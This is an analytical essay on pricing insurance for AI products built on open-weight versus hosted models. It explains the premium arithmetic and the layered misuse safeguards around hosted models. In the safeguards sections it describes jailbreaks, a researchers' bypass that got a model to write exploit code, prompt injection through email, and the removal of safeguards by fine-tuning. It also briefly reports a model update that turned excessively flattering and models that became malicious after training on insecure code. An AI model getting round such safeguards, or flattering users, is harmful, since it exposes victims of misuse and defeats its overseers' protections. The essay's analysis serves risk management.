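# Open-weight models, safeguards and the pricing of AI risk

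## Open-weight models, hosted models and how AI risk is insured

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A hosted model runs on a provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. Businesses build products on both kinds and increasingly want insurance against the harm those products might cause. Companies that host models usually add protections against misuse, but most of these are not included when someone downloads the weights. It is unsettled whether insurers should therefore charge more to cover systems built on open-weight models.

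Two hypothetical online retailers run the same customer-service agent, which uses a language model to answer questions, look up orders and issue small refunds. Retailer A rents access to a closed model from its developer. Retailer B has downloaded an open-weight model of similar ability and runs it on its own machines. The instructions, customers and refund limit are identical, and both retailers ask the same insurer for the same cover. Should B pay a higher premium, and if so, for what?

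The example is plausible. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international group of AI safety scientists, open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months. That lag matters little for a program that processes refunds.

### Forms of access

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a seven-step scale, from models that nobody outside the developer can access to models released with their data and code and no restrictions on use. An insurer needs to know who runs the copy that the deployer (the business that uses the system and buys the insurance) relies on, and who can switch off that copy's safeguards. Most of the seven steps make no difference to the insurer.

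| Arrangement | Who runs the deployer's copy | Who can switch its safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Closed and hosted | The developer, or a cloud company it has licensed | The developer |
| Restricted to vetted partners | Usually the developer | The developer, on terms it agrees with each partner |
| Open-weight, served by a third party | The hosting company | The hosting company |
| Open-weight, run by the deployer | The deployer | The deployer |

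A model can move down this table as its developer widens access. When the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give this as an example of staged release in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI. They also point out that releasing weights is irreversible, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

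Open-weight models are not necessarily open source. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have downloadable weights but a restrictive licence and no training code. The weights are what count for insurance, since they are enough to run and change the model.

Openness and the absence of safeguards are different properties, so the table is not in itself a ranking from safe to dangerous. On this point of definition, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is right to complain that policy debate has settled on "open equals dangerous, closed equals safe". An open-weight model normally comes with some training to refuse harmful requests. Its developer can also publish a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, for deployers to run alongside it. A company that serves the model to others can check accounts and watch for abuse much as a closed provider does.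 Hosting a model does not guarantee that its safeguards hold. Tse and colleagues note that some providers let customers train a hosted model further, which can override its guardrails.

Openness does change who can remove the safeguards. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) think filters are well worth releasing with open weights, but add that anyone who holds the model can trivially disable them. Bengio and colleagues similarly say that both open-weight and hosted models can have safeguards, but that those on open-weight models are easier to remove.

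Retailer B could switch off its own filter, but it has no reason to. A criminal would have a reason, but would be using a separate copy of the weights, which B's filter does not cover. The main concern about B is that it may never have installed a filter. Running downloaded weights with only the safeguards trained into them is a bare deployment, and many open-weight systems are not bare. An insurer that asked only whether a model was open or closed would put a bare deployment and a carefully guarded one in the same class.

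### What goes into a premium

The standard account of insurance pricing is simple, at least on paper. Werner and Modlin (2016), in *Basic Ratemaking*, the textbook of the Casualty Actuarial Society, start from what they call the fundamental insurance equation:

Premium = losses + cost of handling claims + other expenses + underwriting profit

An insurer sells a policy before it knows what the claims will cost, so it bases the price on the expected loss, the average total it predicts it will pay in claims. *Chapter 10 Premium Foundations*, from OpenActTexts' free actuarial textbook, expresses this as the expected number of claims multiplied by the average cost of each. Anything the insurer adds to the expected loss is called a loading.

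Werner and Modlin give a small worked example. An insurer expects $300 of losses and claim-handling costs per policy and has $25 of fixed expenses. Another 25% of the premium goes on costs that rise with it, such as commissions and premium taxes, and the insurer wants 10% as profit. The premium is then

($300 + $25) ÷ (1 − 0.25 − 0.10) = $500

Of that $500, $300 pays for claims, $25 for fixed costs, $125 for variable costs and $50 is profit.

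Insurers include a profit margin because they have to hold capital in case claims are worse than expected, and whoever supplies that capital wants a return. IRMI's *The Evolution of Commercial Insurance Pricing* describes older commercial pricing that fixed the margin at 2.5% or 5% of expected loss, without considering capital. The modern view is that the margin should depend on the pattern of losses as well as their average. If one fault can produce claims from many policyholders at once, which insurers call accumulation risk, the insurer needs more capital to cover the same expected loss. A and B could therefore have identical expected losses and still deserve different premiums, and it is not obvious in advance which of them would pay more.

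A rating factor is a feature of the insured that raises or lowers the premium, such as a sprinkler system in a warehouse. If the insurer came to believe that B's choice of model raised expected losses by a fifth, from $300 to $360, the same calculation would give a premium of about $592, an increase of roughly 18%. The one-fifth figure is invented, and the difficult part is finding the real one, which might be zero.

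Errors in either direction hurt the insurer. If it ignores a feature that predicts losses, safer firms notice they are overpaying and leave, while riskier ones stay. This is adverse selection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurance for AI agents is especially prone to it because deployers know far more about their own safeguards than insurers do. (The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a certification standard for AI agents and presumably gains if insurers reward safeguards.) If the insurer instead charges more for a feature that does not predict losses, a well-run retailer B will take its business elsewhere.

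The price a customer sees can also differ from the price an actuary can justify. OpenActTexts calls the cost-based figure a technical price and notes that in some markets it is only one input to what insurers charge. An insurer might therefore leave a justified surcharge for open weights out of its quotes if competitors don't charge one.

### Which policies can respond to an AI loss

No single policy covers all the ways AI can go wrong. Commercial general liability insurance covers outsiders' claims for bodily injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, including some that arise from advertising. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, covers negligent mistakes in a service, and technology companies buy a version tailored to software. Cyber insurance covers data breaches, ransomware and network outages, including the cost of cleaning up after them. A few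 insurers now sell dedicated AI policies that cover named perils such as data leakage or hallucination (a model presenting something false as fact). Trout and colleagues report that these policies currently pay at most $50 million. Policies for company directors and for employment disputes can also cover AI claims, for instance over a biased hiring tool, but they are less relevant to misuse.

The distinction between first-party losses and liability applies across these types. First-party losses fall on the policyholder's own money, data or operations, while liability arises when somebody else suffers the harm and sues. If someone tricks a retailer's agent into paying false refunds, the retailer loses money directly. If someone tricks the agent into revealing customers' addresses, the retailer bears direct costs and may also face lawsuits.

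Which policy pays depends mostly on how the claimant frames the claim. The US law firm Fenwick makes this point in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, warning that one AI system can generate claims under several policies, each with different gaps. The model's licence does not affect which policy pays. A leak of customer data, for example, is a data breach whether the weights were open or closed.

Three terms describe how a policy treats AI:

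- Silent cover neither mentions AI losses nor rules them out, so the insurer may have to pay for something it never priced.
- Affirmative cover names AI losses as covered.
- An exclusion removes them.

Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still under silent cover as of March 2026, although insurers have begun to write exclusions. An insurer can charge more for open weights only if it has asked about AI. Under silent cover insurers haven't asked, so retailers A and B probably pay the same.

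### Three routes from misuse to an insured loss

Some AI losses involve no misuse. Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot invented when a customer simply asked a question, and safeguards against misuse would not have prevented this. Such mistakes may well make up a large part of the expected loss for an ordinary customer-service agent, and they limit how much differences in misuse safeguards could change the premium.

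Where there is misuse, it can reach an insurer in quite different ways.

**An outsider manipulates the deployer's system.** The attacker might use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block, or hide instructions in an email that the agent reads and follows. The agent then pays out refunds or hands over customer records. The retailer's cyber insurer is most likely to pay for the response to a breach, and the cyber or professional liability policy may cover customers' lawsuits. Cover for stolen refunds is less certain and depends on the policy wording. These losses all fall under the deployer's own insurance, so this route affects its premium most directly.

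The model's safeguards do not necessarily decide the outcome. Trout and colleagues describe how an autonomous agent broke into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, and within two hours could read and write to its database. It could also have rewritten the AI's standing instructions. The agent got in through a flaw in the platform, so it is not clear that a model with stronger safeguards would have kept it out.

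**A customer or employee uses the system to harm someone else.** A customer might get the retailer's agent to write fake delivery notices and send them to strangers, or an employee might use it to find a former partner's address. The victim may sue the retailer for failing to prevent this. If the retailer is legally responsible, its general or professional liability insurer will probably pay, unless an exclusion applies.

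That condition is quite uncertain. Insurance works best for accidental losses, and an employee's deliberate act is an accident only from the employer's point of view, so insurers may resist paying. If the retailer is not responsible, the loss stays with the victim or the victim's insurer. The model's own safeguards are more likely to matter here than in the McKinsey case, because a customer who works through B's chat window cannot retrain the model or delete its filter, so B's protections stay in place.

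**A criminal with no link to the deployer runs the model against a victim.** The criminal downloads the same weights that B uses, strips out the safeguards and writes malware or fraudulent messages. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The victim's cyber or crime insurer pays, if the victim has one. Fenwick reports that some cyber insurers have added wording to confirm that they cover AI-driven attacks and deepfake fraud. B's insurer pays nothing, because using the same weights as the criminal does not make B liable.

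Either retailer could be the victim of an attack, in which case its own cyber insurer would pay. But the chance of an attack depends on what tools criminals have, and A is as exposed as B to a criminal using an open-weight model. If anything, this is a reason to charge both retailers more.

Bengio and colleagues observe that the law has not settled who is liable for harm done with a modified open-weight model. A deployer that alters a model and publishes its own version is in a weaker legal position than one that only runs the model, as most deployers, and certainly most retailers, do.

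### Where the views divide

One view is that the insurer should base the premium on the model's safeguards. A hosted model comes with a safeguard package, meaning everything the provider adds to limit misuse, from refusal training to the power to cut off an account. On this view, if B's system lacks most of that package, B should pay a higher premium, just as the owner of a warehouse without sprinklers would.

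Others would base the premium on the deployed system. In their view, B's losses depend on what its agent is allowed to do, who checks its work and which protections B has added itself. They see "open-weight" as at best a rough proxy for these facts, which the insurer could ask about directly.

On the remaining view, open weights may make misuse more common but do not add to the claims on B's policy. If criminals with their own copies of the model cause most of the damage, the losses fall on victims and their insurers, and a surcharge on B would collect money for claims that B's insurer will never receive.

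These views differ more over quantities than over principle. The case for the surcharge depends on how much harder safeguards make misuse, and on whether B can rebuild at a tolerable cost what A gets with its subscription. It depends at least as much on what share of the claims on a policy like theirs comes from misuse through the deployer's own system. Someone who thinks that safeguards are strong, hard to replace and relevant to most claims should support the surcharge. Doubt about any of these weakens the case, and insurers so far have little claims data to settle the question.

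## The safeguards around a hosted model and what is lost on download

Most of the protections in Retailer A's subscription run on the provider's servers. The only protection that comes with Retailer B's download is the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

Claude Fable 5, a closed model from the US developer Anthropic, illustrates what the layers do because Anthropic offers the same model with two levels of protection. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strict new safeguards and gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies access to Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards. The two have identical weights, so any difference in what they will do comes from the protections around them. Newer versions have followed, most recently the one in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, but the events of June show more of the layers.

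Safeguards can make a large difference. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions reports that Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts, with some of the browser's defences removed. Fable 5.1's safeguards pass tasks like this to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does on cybersecurity tests. These tests didn't include attempts to get round the safeguards, which a serious attacker would make.

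Mythos 5 still differs from a downloaded model because Anthropic chooses who may use it, records what they do with it and can cut off their access.

### The path of a dangerous request

Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks Fable 5 to write ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment.

The model itself is meant to refuse harmful requests. Developers typically train it to do so by having people rate its answers and then training it on the ratings. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with the additional production safeguards switched off, using harmful prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model's answers were harmless 94.67% of the time when it had no standing instructions, and 99.53% of the time with the instructions that Anthropic uses on its own chat site. It refused none of the sensitive but acceptable requests without those instructions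 and 0.34% with them.

Many of the failures were partial. The model declined the explicit request but then gave related practical detail, which Anthropic's deliberately strict grading counted as a failure. In long conversations it sometimes loosened a limit it had set earlier, or helped before establishing what the user wanted.

Retailer A would not automatically get the higher of those two scores, because it connects its agent to the model through a programming interface (an API) and so has to write its own standing instructions. B could write very similar instructions.

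Safety classifiers provide a second check that does not depend on the model refusing. The original design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one classifier to check the incoming request and another to check the answer as the model produced it. The developers trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and block. An input classifier would catch the ransomware request if the attacker worded it openly, and an output classifier might still recognise the resulting code if the attacker disguised the request.

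But an answer can look harmless when a classifier checks it without the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both together. This was more robust but cost about 50% more to run, so they split the work into two stages. A cheap first stage screens everything, and a more accurate second stage examines only what the first flags, which was about a tenth of traffic in one version. The first stage can be oversensitive because it doesn't block anything on its own.

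The first stage of the final design is a probe, a very small classifier that uses numbers the main model has already computed while processing the text, so it adds almost no computation. The second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier, partly because the two tend to detect different signs of harm. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers follow the same general design.

The newer design also blocks far fewer legitimate requests. Cunningham and colleagues report that the 2025 system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs. Their own system flagged 0.05% of exchanges when they ran it on live traffic without letting it block anything.

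Those figures are for classifiers that cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's classifiers also cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers, and work on building rival frontier models. Anthropic says they triggered in just under 5% of sessions at launch. The 5% isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests, but broader coverage clearly inconveniences more people.

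The coverage has limits that matter for insurance. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and other malware, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual uses, such as testing a company's defences by attacking them, which they also block for general users.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, which they allow in many cases and block in many others.
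- Benign uses, such as debugging and installing security updates, which they should allow.

These classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded topics but does not specify which. So the full system applies to the ransomware request, but if a customer asks A's agent to write fake delivery notices, there may be little more than refusal training and any later monitoring to prevent it. A retailer's insurer is probably more likely to receive a claim over the fake notices than over ransomware.

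### Fallback, monitoring and bans

When one of Fable 5's classifiers fires in Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answers instead and the app tells the user. At launch, the weaker model was always Opus 4.8. The fallback mainly reduces the harm from false positives, since a student with an innocent biology question gets a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal. But a request for ransomware also reaches Opus 4.8, and the outcome then depends on that model's safeguards and its more limited abilities.

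The API, by contrast, blocks a flagged request and returns a reason unless the business using it has switched on fallback, according to the system card for the June models (Anthropic, 2026). If A has overlooked this setting, a shopper whose request a classifier flags gets no answer.

Classifiers can miss an attack that someone spreads over many requests. Anthropic therefore keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other cloud companies, and searches it for such attacks. This monitoring blocks no legitimate requests, but it reduces customers' privacy somewhat, and the attacker may already have an answer by the time anyone notices.

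Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* acknowledges that the retention rule puts the company at a real disadvantage with customers, and Anthropic has since softened the rule. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a system that stores the records in the customer's own cloud account, where the customer will do any human review by default. Until that system is ready, eligible businesses can use the model with no retention. Two companies using the same closed model may therefore have different levels of monitoring, and an insurer would have to ask which level applies to the company it covers.

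If monitoring reveals the attacker, Anthropic can close the account. This works less well against people who can easily open another. Anthropic reports that operations to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts.

Account checks also give a provider limited information about its users. In June 2026, Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time. If the ransomware request came through A's chat window, the account at risk would be A's, and Anthropic might not know which customer typed it.

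Legitimate specialists are most likely to run into these safeguards, so Anthropic vets them and relaxes the safeguards for those it approves. Its Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use certain models with fewer restrictions. By default, participants may work only on their own organisation's systems, and Anthropic generally requires them to accept data retention.

### The safety margin

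A classifier effectively scores each exchange and blocks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, the additional harmless requests blocked can far outnumber the additional harmful ones caught.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every million requests are harmful. At one threshold, the classifier catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of legitimate requests, or about 500. At a lower threshold, it catches 99 and wrongly blocks 1%, or about 10,000. The lower threshold therefore stops four more harmful requests but blocks about 9,500 more legitimate ones. The extra blocking is easy to defend if those four requests concern biological weapons, but hard to defend for refund fraud.

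Anthropic deliberately sets its thresholds low enough to block some requests it believes are probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the margin for Fable 5 as much larger than in any of the company's earlier launches.

Biology was the extreme case. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. Biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model dropped by about 85% in testing, which suggests that most of what the original classifier blocked was harmless. Requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still go to the weaker model.

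The safety margin also limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but the request falls within the safety margin or sometimes in the ambiguous area next to it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. The person seeking ransomware might get help with routine security checks from a minor jailbreak, one component of an attack from a narrow one, and help with the entire operation from a universal one.

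Readers therefore can't learn much about the danger from news that someone has "jailbroken" a model, so Anthropic and several partners are drafting a severity scale.

### The Amazon bypass

The distinction mattered within days of Fable 5's release. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

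The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic considers the bypass minor. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it offers some evidence. It gave the same tasks to other models, and many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration. If those tests are right, the bypass would have given an attacker nothing they could not already get elsewhere. The government evidently took the report more seriously, at least at first.

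Anthropic fixed the problem with a retrained classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so an insurer cannot use it to judge how the classifier would perform against a new one. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which inconveniences programmers who had nothing to do with the incident.

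Anthropic reversed much of this loss in September with Fable 5.1. It expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, partly because of better classifiers and partly because of a change in policy. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not write exploits for them. This is close to most of what the Amazon researchers had obtained, which Anthropic had retrained a classifier to stop only two months earlier. A false-positive rate therefore depends both on how accurately the safeguards work and on what the provider wants to block, which can change.

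For a hosted model, a fix like this reaches every user at once, without customers having to install anything. Withdrawing the model is cruder because it stops legitimate requests as well as harmful ones, which can be a serious loss for businesses that rely on it. Providers can also take the milder step of restoring an earlier version. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that an update had made the model excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm.

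### OpenAI and Google

Other leading developers also use layered safeguards. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all strengthened the protections on new models during 2025, after their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create a biological weapon. The companies described adding tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. Casper and colleagues, citing documents from the same three companies, describe a similar mix of training, content classifiers and enforcement of usage policies.

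As of late 2025, the companies' safeguards shared a common outline, but their classifiers may not cover the same topics or block similar numbers of harmless requests. An insurer therefore shouldn't apply Anthropic's percentages to a system built on an OpenAI or Google model.

Developers layer safeguards so that one layer can stop attacks that another misses. If three layers each missed a tenth of attacks, and their failures were unrelated, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three. Real layers do less well because a disguise that gets an attack past one layer may also get it past the next, but they are still harder to get past than a single layer.

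### What changes when the weights are public

The table compares three settings. An "optional" layer is present only if someone chooses to provide it, and the bare deployment is the setting where no one has provided any.

| Layer | Closed and hosted | Open-weight, served by a third party | Bare deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Present | Usually present, but the host can change it | Usually present, but the deployer can change it |
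| Input and output classifiers | Present at leading developers | Optional for the host | Absent; optional for the deployer |
| Fallback to a weaker model | Present in some products, optional in others | Optional for the host | Absent; optional for the deployer |
| Account checks, monitoring and bans | Present, with exceptions for some customers | Optional for the host | Absent; optional for the deployer's own users, impossible for the developer |
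| Fixes that reach every user | Present | Optional for the host's users, impossible for other copies | Impossible for the developer to impose |
| Withdrawal of the model | Present | Possible for the host's service, impossible for other copies | Impossible for the developer |

The middle column shows what a host can do, which may be quite different from what a particular host does. The gaps in the last column are partly a result of how the column is defined, and a careful deployer could fill many of them.

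On a hosted service, the provider's software runs classifiers between the request and the answer, and the user can't remove them. Anyone who has the weights can leave the classifiers out, because the model works without them.

Refusal training survives the download because it is part of the weights. But it discourages the model from using dangerous knowledge without necessarily removing it, and further training can change the weights again. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so developers can only hope to make this laborious.

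Further training can also make a model less safe by accident. Casper and colleagues cite research in which even well-intentioned training brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been relatively safe. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers trained them to write insecure code. If B trains its model on old customer-service conversations, it might weaken the refusals, and it would not find out unless it tested for this. A runs the same risk if it trains its hosted model further.

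A developer cannot recall released weights because they are files that work without a connection to its servers. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could reverse its update to GPT-4o but not its release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. A developer also cannot watch what happens on other people's machines, so it may never learn about misuse that a hosted provider would see in its records.

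If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, Anthropic could still have responded to the Amazon report by publishing a better classifier. Retailer B could have installed it to protect its chat window from that technique, and would also have avoided the June suspension. But a criminal with a separate copy of the model would have ignored the new classifier.

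## The case for charging more when a model lacks safeguards

Trout and colleagues make the fullest argument for basing premiums on safeguards in their July 2026 paper, a plan for insuring AI agents. They want insurers to find out which protections a system has, test them, and charge less where they work well. They argue that an insurer that charges everyone the same will attract the worst risks and give nobody a reason to improve.

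The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which led the paper, offers AI insurance and maintains AIUC-1, a certification standard whose holders must pass technical tests every quarter. The paper recommends that insurers reward both certification and regular testing. It discloses the conflict of interest where it compares AIUC-1 with three alternatives, and says the same criteria were applied to all four. The conflict is a reason to check whether discounts for safeguards correspond to lower losses, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

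Trout and colleagues mention open-source models only in passing, as one way for developers to depend less on a few large providers, and do not call for a surcharge on open weights. Applying their argument to Retailer B goes further than they do, and could be wrong even if they are right about safeguards.

### The pricing formula

The paper gives a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

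Multiplying the first three terms gives the expected loss. Severity is the cost of an incident. Insurers can estimate it from past AI incidents and from similar incidents without AI, since a data breach costs much the same whether a chatbot or an employee caused it. For the worst cases, the paper proposes estimating severity through red teaming, in which testers attack the system to see how much damage they can do.

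Probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use. Insurers have few AI claims to count, so the proposal is to estimate it from performance evaluations, which run the system on realistic tasks and record how often it fails. Exposure is the amount of use. Insurers usually approximate it by revenue or company size, but a firm with one rarely used document summariser may have the same revenue as a firm with many AI customer-service agents.

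The other terms adjust the result. "System specification", which includes safeguards, raises or lowers the premium for features associated with higher or lower losses, even if nobody knows exactly how much each contributes. "Sector" reflects the cost of mistakes in a line of business, which is higher in financial services than in retail stock control. The accumulation loading covers the chance that one fault produces many claims, and dividing by one minus the profit margin adds the insurer's profit.

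Some invented figures show how the terms combine. Suppose each retailer's agent handles 100,000 conversations a year, one conversation in a million leads to an insured loss, and the average loss is $3,000. Each retailer's expected loss is $300 a year. With system and sector factors of 1, an accumulation loading of 1.1 and a profit margin of 10%, Retailer A pays about $367. If the insurer gives B's system a factor of 1.2, B pays $440.

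B's premium is exactly 20% higher because the formula has no term for expenses. In the textbook equation, which includes fixed costs, the same increase in expected loss raised the premium by about 18%. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of how firms adopt AI, uses a base premium with separate components for expected loss, stress losses and expenses. A working insurer would need a formula closer to that one.

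The system factor has a more serious problem. If the insurer estimates probability by testing B's actual system, the missing filter has already raised the estimate, so raising the system factor as well would charge B twice for the same gap. The factor makes sense for features the tests did not capture, or when the insurer has no tests and starts from an industry average.

### Precedents for rating by features

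The authors model feature rating on property insurance in fire-prone areas, where underwriters consider the slope of the land, the prevailing wind, nearby brush, building materials and local fire services. They think the basic characteristics of AI agents are easier to confirm than these. That seems a little optimistic, because a deployer can switch off a filter the day after an inspection, while the slope of the land stays the same.

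Their list of things an underwriter should ask about includes input and output filters, rate limits and fallback mechanisms, but not whether the weights are open. Filters and fallback mechanisms are among the layers B loses by downloading a model.

Nuclear insurance provides the largest differential. Trout and colleagues report that insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, citing Gudgel's (2023) history of the American industry, *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*. *Engineering for Safety*, a page from American Nuclear Insurers, confirms the general practice, stating that the insurer's engineers inspect sites partly to collect information for underwriting and rating.

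Nuclear insurers also had very little claims data. They estimated about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, while a government report from the same period estimated one every 20,000. Trout and colleagues cite a later study that found the insurers' estimate to be the right order of magnitude. So expert inspection can sometimes make up for a short loss record. But plant owners buy $500 million of private liability cover, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, and the premiums for that much cover pay for a lot of engineering work that a retailer's premium is too small to fund.

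Cyber insurance is closer to the retailers' situation. Trout and colleagues say that cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25% to firms with excellent security, such as multi-factor authentication, software that detects intrusions on individual devices, and reliable backups.

Insurers began offering discounts for security measures before they could have known what those measures were worth. A book summary from getAbstract describes an internet liability policy that AIG underwrote from 1997, with premiums starting at $2,500 a year and a 25% discount for firms with a particular security certificate. The policy's creator had little actuarial data, so the existence of a discount doesn't show that anyone had measured the reduction in losses. Schneier (2017), in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*, quotes a study which found that many policies used a simple flat rate, while more sophisticated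 ones took the applicant's security controls into account.

Fire insurance has the best-developed scoring system. The Fire Suppression Rating Schedule gives American communities between 0 and 105.5 points for their emergency communications, fire department and water supply, and property insurers charge less where scores are higher. A companion schedule uses more than 1,200 data points to score how well communities adopt and enforce building codes. Trout and colleagues imagine a similar composite score for AI agents, based on the agents' guardrails, monitoring, governance and performance under stress tests.

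Fire scoring may be the best precedent for a surcharge on open weights, although the paper doesn't use it that way. The score applies to a whole community, so a warehouse owner pays less for insurance because of a fire department that somebody else runs. Retailer A similarly benefits from a provider that watches for attacks and fixes weaknesses, while a bare deployment is like a warehouse outside the fire department's area. The comparison is weaker on evidence. The fire schedule descends from one published in 1915, and insurers have had a century of fires to check it against, but they have no comparable record for AI models.

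### Adverse selection and incentives

The adverse-selection argument needs four premises:

1. Safeguards make a substantial difference to claims.
2. Deployers know more about their own safeguards than the insurer does.
3. The insurer, unable to tell good systems from bad, charges one price.
4. Deployers with good safeguards can buy cover elsewhere or go without.

Suppose half the customers have systems with safeguards and an expected loss of $300, and the other half have systems without them and an expected loss of $600. A single price would have to cover the average loss of $450. Customers with safeguards would pay $150 more than their expected loss and would start to leave, so the average loss among those who stayed would rise towards $600.

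To support the first premise, Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from leading models. The results varied dramatically between models of similar ability and age, apparently because their safeguards differed. This shows that safeguards can change what a model reveals, but not how much they change the claims of a business whose agent answers questions about parcels.

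The second premise is doubtful for small firms. Retailer B might not know that its download came without a classifier, and the paper notes that policyholders often answer questionnaires wrongly, sometimes through honest misunderstanding. A firm that doesn't know it is a good risk has no reason to leave. But a rival insurer that can recognise good risks could offer those firms a lower price, so the first insurer may lose them anyway.

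The argument about incentives starts from moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once an insurer bears the cost. If B pays the same premium with or without a filter, the filter saves it only the losses that its policy doesn't cover. A price difference gives B another reason to install one. In the earlier textbook example, a $60 increase in expected loss added about $92 to B's premium. If a filter would remove that increase, and the insurer could verify it, B would gain by installing any filter that cost less than $92 a year. (It would even buy one for $80, more than the $60 of claims prevented, because the surcharge also includes commission and profit.)

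Pricing is one of several ways to restore the incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), an earlier paper by the same lead author, also lists deductibles, monitoring, coaching, refusing cover, and refusing claims from policyholders who broke the terms. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law paper, predicts that insurers could act as private regulators, auditing AI systems and charging prohibitive premiums for demonstrably unsafe designs. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy blog, recommends making good risk management a condition of full cover and charging lower premiums to firms that do it well. The post uses cyber insurance as its model and aims to dissuade insurers from excluding AI altogether.

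Anaesthesia is the most encouraging example. American malpractice insurers and anaesthesiologists pooled their claims, worked out safer practices, and cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted them. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues describe the programme as a widely recognised cause of the improvement, though it is hard to separate the effect of the discounts from that of the safety research.

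Their evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. They compare insurers by loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums, and report that the gap between the best and worst quarters of the market widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware surged. They take this as a sign that careful selection and required security controls reduce claims. But sorting insurers by loss ratio guarantees a gap between the top and bottom, and a bad year could widen it through luck. They also cite a survey of German businesses in which cyber losses rose about 70% over four years among insured firms, compared with 250% across the economy, but firms that buy insurance may have been more careful to begin with.

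The incentive argument is also weakest for businesses like the two retailers. Trout finds that insurance has much less potential to reduce harm when risks are small, because market pressure and liability already push firms to take care. A retailer whose agent issues false refunds, for example, notices the lost money without its insurer's help. Insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophes, which firms tend to neglect.

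### From missing safeguards to open weights

Justifying a surcharge on B requires two more claims. The first is that systems built on open weights tend to lack safeguards that hosted systems have. Bare deployments do lack them, but some open-weight systems don't. The second is that the insurer cannot cheaply find out whether B's system has these safeguards.

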